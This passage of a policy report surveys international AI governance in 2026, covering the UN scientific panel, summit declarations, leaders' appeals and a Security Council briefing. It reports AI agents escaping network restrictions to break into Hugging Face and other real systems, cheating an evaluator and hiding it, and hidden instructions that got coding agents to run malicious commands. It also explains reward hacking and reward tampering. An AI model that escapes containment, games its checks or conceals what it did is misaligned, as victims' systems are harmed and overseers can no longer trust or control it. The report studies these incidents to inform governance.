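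The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not on technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports these reasons but gives none for Paraguay or Tunisia.

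The American worry has some basis, even though the panel has no power to regulate. The panel must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains that it will not set rules or enforce standards. But an official account of the evidence influences what governments regard as reasonable. The panel also comes close to prescribing policy in its July 2026 report. On chatbots that flatter and mislead their users, it writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is a policy recommendation by any ordinary standard. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*.

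The resolution also limits the panel to non-military matters. The panel takes this to mean that it can study whether AI helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, but not whether it helps an army.

### What the panel found on each risk

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. The members had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They divided the subject into seven domains:

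- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The table gives the panel's main findings on risk, with the biggest limitation of each.

| Risk | Finding | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Best score at reproducing known software flaws rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year | A benchmark, and defenders gain the same skill |
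| Biological and chemical weapons | AI is lowering the expertise that an attacker needs | Size of the effect poorly understood |
| Loss of control | No scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions | Much of the evidence comes from laboratories |
| Sexual deepfakes of children | About 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries of the global South | An estimate |
| Political manipulation | A model built to persuade moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points | A laboratory result, and the maximum |
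| Chatbots for therapy and company | Reach at least 24% of American adults; harmful responses in 9% of interactions studied | Does not show how many people came to harm |
| Jobs | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell about 15% relative to others; almost no effect in Denmark | Two rich countries |
| Environment | Growing use of energy, water and minerals | No standard way to measure it |

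The figures on cyberattacks have the most support from outside the laboratory. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. With the help of advanced models, it fixed 423 in April 2026. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but by its own numbers the increase is at least 1,300%. AI agents are also targets. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

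Manipulation is hard to classify as either a frontier or an everyday risk. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. False claims were as persuasive as true ones. The panel reports that developers can tune small open models to be as persuasive as frontier models, so a rule that covers only models above a compute threshold would miss much of the problem.

AI use has outpaced research most in mental health. Chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human company does. They also tend to agree with their users, including users who are paranoid or suicidal. The panel refers to documented deaths linked to this behaviour, but most of the details come from lawsuits, in which the companies' responsibility is alleged but not yet proven.

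Unlike the Safety Report, the panel must also cover AI's benefits. Its best examples are specialised programs used in well-organised services. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved patients' sight because a network of clinics was already in place to treat the people it identified.

### Evidence from rich, English-speaking countries

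The panel admits that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. Economic studies focus on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, and the panel warns that their results may not apply "to where two thirds of the world's workers live".

The row on jobs shows how serious this is. The United States and Denmark are both rich, have good statistics and use the same AI products, yet the studies found quite different effects. The panel attributes the gap to institutions, though part of it may arise because the studies measured different things. If institutions matter that much between two rich countries, neither result is a good guide to Bangladesh, where many people work without a contract. The direction of the error is also unclear, because the International Monetary Fund found that fewer jobs in poorer countries are exposed to AI, so both the losses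 and the gains there could be smaller.

Language bias can hide dangers from safety tests conducted in English. Tigrinya has between 7 and 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and machine translation into or out of it has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". More than 7,000 languages are in use worldwide. The panel estimates that over 1,000 of them have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure for AI developers to include them properly, but developers have not yet done so for most of these.

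The Safety Report has a similar weakness and is less explicit about it. It cautions that risks may take different forms in different regions and estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. When few people use AI, researchers have few harms to study, so a lack of evidence from these regions does not mean AI is safe there.

### The evidence dilemma in practice

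Both bodies describe the evidence dilemma as the central difficulty for policymakers, who can act too early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence and act too late. In February 2026, for example, a rule requiring developers to test AI agents only on sealed networks would have looked premature, because the newly published Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause loss of control. By July, agents under test at OpenAI had got past network restrictions and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The UN panel's analysis followed in late September, and a new law would take longer still.

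The Safety Report may have been right, because it reserves "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining control, and people did stop these agents. But an official who wanted proof that a sealed network was necessary would have had to wait for a break-in.

Acting early also has drawbacks. California's compute threshold, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models do not reach, quickly became outdated. Legislators can update such a threshold fairly easily, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Weak evidence should therefore be enough to justify a reversible measure that imposes little burden, especially if it prevents irreversible harm. The AI companies applied roughly this logic in 2025 when they added safeguards against biological misuse without proof that their models would help a novice.

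Another option is to decide on the response before the evidence arrives. Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer agrees in advance to apply specified protections if a model passes a certain test of dangerous ability. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, praises this approach in a foreword to the Safety Report. These commitments avoid an argument about policy during a crisis, but their value depends on the quality of the tests.

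The dilemma also applies to everyday risks. Millions of people already confide in chatbots, and good studies of the long-term effects will take years. Regulators who wait for those studies will be deciding what to do about a habit that is already established.

### The first thematic brief: AI agents and misalignment

The UN panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It examined the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and what it implies about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. The panel used disclosures from both companies, an independent investigation by METR and earlier research. According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's summary of the brief, no human directed the individual steps of the break-in. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

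The brief traces such behaviour to training. Developers reward a model when it scores well on a task, and the model may learn to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In reward tampering, the model interferes with the scoring itself. More capable models are better at finding such loopholes and at hiding what they have done.

Bengio described three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: the AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, it is able to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. He said in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release, that all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". One incident at one company shows that the conditions can coincide, but it is very little evidence of how often they will. The panel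 gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also makes no recommendations, although it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could borrow.

The press release is more dramatic than the brief. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is hard to reconcile with a brief that avoids making predictions. It also acknowledges that the immediate lesson is mundane, since someone overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

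Critics think the mundane lesson should have been the main one. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did "exactly what it was built to do". Its developers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think the panel presented a company's failure as a technical mystery about a machine. They also object to the panel's language, such as its suggestion that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group.

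The complaint about language is fair, because a reader who learns that an agent willingly made a sacrifice will picture something like a person and may forget to ask who gave it access to the network. But the panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The critics also claim more than their account supports. If a company's training reliably produces agents that break into other people's systems, the company is at fault and the agents are also misaligned. Fixing the network would remove only one of Bengio's three conditions.

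The disagreement matters more over remedies. Tucker and colleagues want governments to rely on liability, under which a company pays for the damage it causes. This has a diplomatic advantage, because states can agree that breaking into another firm's computers is unlawful even if they will never agree on the odds of human extinction. Liability also suits this case because the developer and the victim are known. The panel considers liability useful but sees three problems: causation is hard to prove, reasonable care is hard to define, and some losses are too large for one firm to cover. The last is the most serious for frontier risks, since the threat of damages a company could not pay does not deter it much.

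### Has the panel shown that it is independent?

Some of the same critics had already questioned the panel itself. A week after the July report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had not established its independence from either industry or governments. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so she was not opposed to the idea.

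The critics' most convincing point is that the panel discloses too little about its funding and its members' interests. It names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Unlike the European Medicines Agency, it does not publish declarations of its experts' interests. Oweke reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* identifies one at Google DeepMind and another at Microsoft. The critics stress that none of this is evidence of capture, but the missing disclosures leave outsiders unable to check for it.

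Part of the trouble goes back to the negotiations. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries, recalls that his side wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries refused to allow any channel for government influence. Unable to agree, the governments adopted a vague resolution without rules of procedure and left the panel to write its own. Britain asked the new members to write these rules and publish them.

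Tucker and colleagues also object that the July report obscures disagreement. The report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not identify which points members disputed. It shows more of the disagreement in the evidence. On economic growth, for instance, the panel gives forecasts ranging from under 1% extra productivity in ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation.

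The critics are right that the panel warns against relying on companies' own safety tests and then relies on company evidence itself. Its account of the software flaws that AI has found cites Anthropic, whose model found many of them. Often nobody else has the data, but the panel could at least mark which findings depend on a developer's own claims.

Their claim that the report emphasizes catastrophic risk and treats existing harms thinly is weaker, because only one of the seven domain chapters is mainly about security and control, and that chapter also covers the environment. The impression may come from the launch, where Bengio warned of "catastrophic harm". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a different objection, that the report hides the people responsible for AI, but approves of a passage attributing harm mainly to design and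 deployment decisions.

The press release for the September brief comes closest to a reply. It states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". This largely answers the critics' question about whether governments filter the text, as they do with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries they approve line by line. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government. But these assurances do not cover the donors' conditions or the members' financial interests, and in October Tucker and colleagues still complained of the panel's "structural opacity".

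A body that has to keep up with AI can fairly argue that more procedure would slow it down. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment. But publishing 40 declarations of interest would take a few weeks.

### What a second report adds

Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf link the two assessments. Both are members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. A warning that appears in both documents should therefore not count as two independent opinions.

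The overlap is partly deliberate. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to complement the UN panel's work, and each body now does things the other can't. The Safety Report has room to explain in detail how developers test a model for dangerous abilities and why the results can mislead. The UN panel covers child safety, languages, farming and the environment, and its members include researchers from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda. It can also publish quickly, as it did with a brief in September. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

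The panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the July report devotes a chapter to human rights, information and democracy. The UN panel and the Safety Report also differ in political legitimacy. Countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan nominated nobody to the Safety Report's advisory panel, but they had a vote on the UN panel's members and can question its findings at the Global Dialogue. The United States has the same rights but rejects the UN panel, and it nominated no adviser to the 2026 Safety Report. The government with the most influence over frontier developers has therefore endorsed neither the UN panel's membership nor the report.

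The evidence is thinnest on frontier risks, and the two groups of experts overlap most there, so an independent review would be more useful than another summary of the same studies. The panel could provide one by assigning the subject to members who had no role in the Safety Report and publishing any disagreement. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

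## Summits and leaders' appeals: how the agenda moved from safety to development and back

The scientific assessments describe the dangers of AI and leave the response to governments. Leaders have mostly responded by signing short, non-binding texts at summits. Between November 2023 and February 2026, the emphasis of these texts moved from frontier risk to access and economic growth. In autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems, frontier risk returned to the top of the agenda. Many governments now wanted any agreement on it to include help for poorer countries.

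### What signing a declaration involves

The host government usually writes the first draft of a summit declaration and sends it to the countries it has invited. Their officials negotiate the wording over the following weeks, and any government can demand a weaker sentence or refuse to sign. Little is usually left to decide by the time the leaders arrive. The verbs are a good guide to how the bargaining went, because governments tend to "welcome" or "recognise" work they don't intend to pay for and save "commit" and "resolve" for things they have agreed to do.

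Unlike a treaty, a declaration needs no ratification, so a minister can sign it without asking parliament. The next government can drop it with no consequence except embarrassment. Further action depends on the practical arrangements that come with the text, such as a required report or a date for the next meeting. At Bletchley, the British digital secretary named the next two hosts, South Korea and France, in her opening remarks, according to Computer Weekly.

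Leaders' appeals involve less bargaining because one or two governments write the text and invite others to sign it. Governments that disagree don't sign. A call to action at the end of a conference is even less formal, because it may come from the organisers and participants without any list of signatory states.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Ten of the countries were lower-income under the World Bank's classification at the time, including India, Nigeria and Rwanda. The governments made specific promises only on frontier risk, but they also acknowledged "significant risks" in "domains of daily life", such as health and education, according to the UK Government's published text.

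Access to AI got little attention. *Bletchley Park the quest for AI safety* (2023) quotes the relevant passage, in which the governments envisage approaches that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", but no government promised to fund such an approach.

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a second text that went further on frontier risk than the Bletchley Declaration had. They singled out the danger that a model could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to discuss them next at the French summit. China signed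 neither text. Companies made separate safety pledges at the same summit.

The Paris statement of February 2025 left out the thresholds. Its title was "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", and its first priority was to reduce digital divides by making AI accessible. Other priorities concerned jobs, energy use and market concentration. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, but the risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", meaning false or manipulated content.

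About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris summit statement, including China, India and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government, which had started the summit series, found that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was moving away from international safety rules altogether, and its vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

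India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a lower-income country, in New Delhi in February 2026. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, an AFP report, counts 86 countries that signed the declaration, including the United States and China, which had not both signed one since Bletchley. The declaration listed several voluntary initiatives but contained no concrete commitment to regulate AI, and critics called it too generic to protect the public. Its best-known sentence is "AI’s promise is best realised only when its benefits are shared by humanity."

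| Text | Signatories | Frontier risk | Everyday harm | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Main subject, with specific commitments | Governments welcome work done elsewhere | Help that "could" strengthen capacity |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Help with weapons; promise of shared thresholds | Brief | One of three themes, under "inclusivity" |
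| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, without the US and UK | Praise for earlier summits, no new commitment | Jobs, environment, false information | First priority |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the US and China | General call for "secure" AI | General call for "trustworthy" AI | Central theme, through voluntary initiatives |

Everyday harms such as sexual deepfakes and discrimination were not the main subject of any of these texts. When frontier risk stopped being the main subject, access and growth replaced it.

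Part of the change came from the hosts, who each named their own summit and wrote the first draft. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France chose "Action" and India chose "Impact". The wider guest list also contributed, because most of the governments that joined after Bletchley have no frontier developer to supervise, and a lack of affordable AI is often a more pressing problem for them than a model that is too capable. Getting 86 governments to agree on a limit is also harder than getting 28 to agree, especially when both the United States and China have to accept it.

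People who cared mainly about frontier risk saw this as the summit series losing its purpose. India's side can reasonably answer that a meeting of 28 invited countries had no particular right to set priorities for the rest. But the New Delhi summit could have included more countries and still kept one specific commitment on frontier risk, and it did not.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The incidents of 2026 made the subject much harder to avoid. Besides the July break-in at Hugging Face, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a May break-in at RubyGems, a code-sharing service, in which OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack counts about 17,600 actions by the agents over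 five days.

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a one-page appeal. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
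- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The last request revives the idea of thresholds, which ministers agreed at Seoul to work on, though nobody has yet said what they are. The word "explore" is also cautious, since a government can explore an institution for years without creating it.

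Only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory, as the first request asks; a company can only promise to test its own models. The appeal's signatories lead governments, but most would need new laws to require testing, and the text does not commit them to propose any. One exception is Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, which already enforces safety duties on the most capable models under the AI Act.

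Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed the appeal when it came out, according to the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan. None of the companies with the strongest models is based in the 20 countries, so the signatories were mostly asking for restraint from other countries' industries.

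Still, the list grew quickly, reaching 32 states and the Commission by 20 November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027.

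The appeal also differs from the Bletchley Declaration on access. In 2023, governments mentioned measures that "could" help developing countries. The 2026 signatories want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries", and they treat access to evaluation as part of safety. This probably helped win over Kenya and South Africa. The appeal does not cover everyday harms.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

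France followed with a text that companies could also sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments at the launch on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies and four civil society organisations joined them. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

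This text also comes from Paris, but it has almost nothing else in common with the Paris statement of February 2025. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation.

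The promise to publish is the most useful part because outsiders can check whether OpenAI's results are in the repository. The promise to comply is weaker than it sounds, since a company already has to obey binding rules where it operates, and many countries have no frontier safety standards.

In a video message two weeks later, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they get access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by then. The condition would matter a great deal if the EU adopted it, but France can't impose it on the EU's single market alone.

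### What Bengio, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called a meeting for 23 September, two days after the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. The Council had discussed AI before. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) says that Britain held the first formal meeting during its presidency in July 2023 and the United States held the second during its own in December 2024. South Korea held a third in September 2025, and much of that debate was about weapons and warfare. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that the American delegate at that meeting called a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress.

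The 2026 Security Council meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. Because the Council deals with international peace and security, France had to explain why the subject belonged there. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) summarises France's argument that AI gives more people access to expertise they can use for harm in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, who had signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

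Four people from outside government briefed the Council. Bengio described three threats that no country can contain alone: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before going ahead, so the burden of proof falls on the company.

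Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks. He also wanted fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

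Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to evaluate frontier models and verify that states keep their commitments, common global tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

The three agreed on a lot, particularly on sharing information about incidents. They differed mainly on how far outsiders should be able to stop a company. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and keep them safe. Bengio said at the same meeting that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to risks they themselves call catastrophic. If Bengio is right, Altman's rule, taken literally, would already forbid some of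 what the leading companies are building. Altman's principle alone could leave the developer to judge its own evidence, whereas an outside licensing authority would settle such a dispute.

Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Any single company can slow down, but if it does so alone it may lose customers to a less careful rival, which is why the companies want rules that apply to everyone. Bengio's own requests for international agreements suggest that voluntary restraint would not be enough.

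The other speaker was Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. He was less worried about powerful AI itself than about who has it. He warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He asked for mandatory sharing of full records of what agents do, and for wider use of open-source tools. The request for open tools conflicts with some of the other requests, because a licence is hard to enforce on a model that anyone can download.

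Some observers suspect that executives talk about catastrophe to advertise how powerful their products are. Bengio acknowledged this suspicion but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. His reply is convincing for this meeting, since a company gains little from admitting that its agents broke into another firm.

The meeting was a briefing, where members listen and state their positions, and it created no obligations. The United States and China took opposite positions on global governance of AI. On the same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the week's calls but added in *World leaders at the UN call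 to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions.

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Many of these speakers were worried about things other than loss of control. Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but its vice-president now told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this and similar statements. Türkiye's president, by contrast, wanted a UN convention on AI.

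### Bridgetown joins safety to capacity

Barbados and the UN hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026 to bring these two camps together. The UN had expected about 150 participants, but *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organisers planned no negotiated text and left military AI out of the discussion.

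At the summit, Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand, "It’s not a treaty, it’s not regulation". Countries could use it to build up their national arrangements.

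Guterres proposed an ambitious timetable, urging member states to develop the framework within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The formal request from Bridgetown was only that they "begin discussions". The UN took almost 22 months just to convene the Global Dialogue. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade member states.

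Guterres argued that the UN should have this task because it is the only body in which the whole world has a seat. He said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because all of UNESCO's member states adopted its Recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but it probably reflects how little most of these countries had been involved. According to the United Nations, Guterres had put safety first among four priorities at the Dialogue, arguing that when countries agree on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology".

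The case for treating safety and capacity as one problem is strongest for testing and emergencies. Gill pointed out that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for a security breach. Citing the World Bank, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them have no team to receive an alert about a dangerous agent. The UN panel's brief on capacity-building, published the day before the summit, recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find out where the systems fail. Testing a health chatbot in a Caribbean creole, for example, would both protect patients and train local testers.

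Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the same connection as the leader of a small country that buys AI systems. According to 谭, she argued that a country cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate these systems. An interviewer asked whether a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both and wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale".

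Such a switch is technically simple for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can block a country's users. It would not stop an open-weight model already running on local machines, or an agent attacking from abroad. Barbados would also have little bargaining power, since it has fewer than 300,000 people and a large AI company could do without them. A company would find it harder to refuse a condition that all Caribbean states or the whole African Union put into their contracts.

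The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite the title's focus on safety, the document's main reported demand was that governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and proposed shared regional pools of processors. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, was satisfied that the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

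The combination is good politics, since it gives lower-income countries a reason to support frontier safety and gives rich countries a safety reason to pay for capacity. But spending on capacity doesn't always improve safety. Processors that a government buys in the name of safety may serve local start-ups instead, which could be a good use of them but involves no safety testing. And a well-staffed testing office in Bridgetown can tell Barbadians which chatbot to avoid, but it can't stop a developer in California from training a dangerous model. Guterres's other message, that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", is more relevant to that problem. But neither the framework as he outlined it nor the reported demands of the Call to Action would limit how fast developers go.

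### The red lines campaign

A group of campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, during the UN's annual high-level week. It asked governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line here means a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous under any circumstances.

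More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They included ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Three research and advocacy groups organised the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN, and Bengio signed it. Both now chair the UN's scientific panel, so the panel's critics could reasonably point out that its chairs had already taken a position on policy.

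The dangers in the appeal range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and the manipulation of children, so it covers both frontier risks and everyday harms. It does not specify the lines, which made it easy to sign, since an economist worried about jobs and a biologist worried about pathogens could both agree to it. But it left governments the hard task of deciding what the lines should be.

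In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign called for, and they were not close to one. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal contains no prohibition, and at Bridgetown the UN was still asking states to start discussing a non-treaty framework. Amodei's proposal to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons is close to what the campaign wanted, but it came from a company executive, and the Council he addressed took no decision.

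The campaign cited earlier agreements on biological weapons and human cloning, but governments accepted those prohibitions without the enforcement that the campaign considers essential, which suggests why its task was so difficult. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying that states comply, and the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding. A ban on using AI to help anyone make a pathogen would be easy to agree on because nearly every state already forbids biological weapons. A ban on building an AI system that can escape human control would be more valuable, but governments would first have to agree on a test for that ability and then let someone apply it to their companies' unreleased models.

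The deadline did perhaps achieve something smaller by giving officials and journalists a date to measure progress against and putting executives and employees of AI companies on record in favour of binding limits.

### Have declarations changed conduct?

Defenders of declarations can point first to what followed Bletchley. The promised summits in South Korea and France took place, and Bengio's team wrote the scientific report requested at Bletchley. Before 2023 no government had an office for testing frontier models, and by the end of 2024 several had linked theirs in a network. A treaty on frontier AI would have taken years to negotiate and might have been outdated by the time it took effect. On this view, a declaration is an easy first step, and the company pledges at Seoul gave outsiders specific commitments to check.

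The case against the summit declarations is that they did little to change behaviour. Governments warned about control at Bletchley, and less than three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ministers at Seoul agreed to work on risk thresholds, but the Paris statement had none. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, then refused at Paris after a change of president. The declarations may also do some harm if they let leaders appear to have dealt with a problem. Some of the apparent successes are hard to credit to the summits, since Britain had started building its testing team months before Bletchley, and companies have commercial and legal reasons to test their models whatever governments sign.

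The summits' effect on companies remains a matter of judgement, because nobody can know what companies would have done over the past three years without them. The record on governments' own promises is clearer. Governments mostly kept promises that a few willing states could carry out by paying for staff, such as the scientific report, but did not keep those that required many states to agree on a limit. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because a report restricts no one, while a threshold could block a company's next model.

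If the pattern holds, the new texts will have uneven results. The repository in the Paris Call should be the easiest promise to keep, since its signatories already have the test results and need nobody else's permission. Any country can require testing before release by passing a law, and the 32 states behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal could begin with their own. An international institution with powers of verification is much less likely while the United States objects to global governance. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, just over seven months after the Paris Call. If the signatories are keeping their promise, the repository should contain some results by then.

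## Frontier models: company pledges and joint government testing

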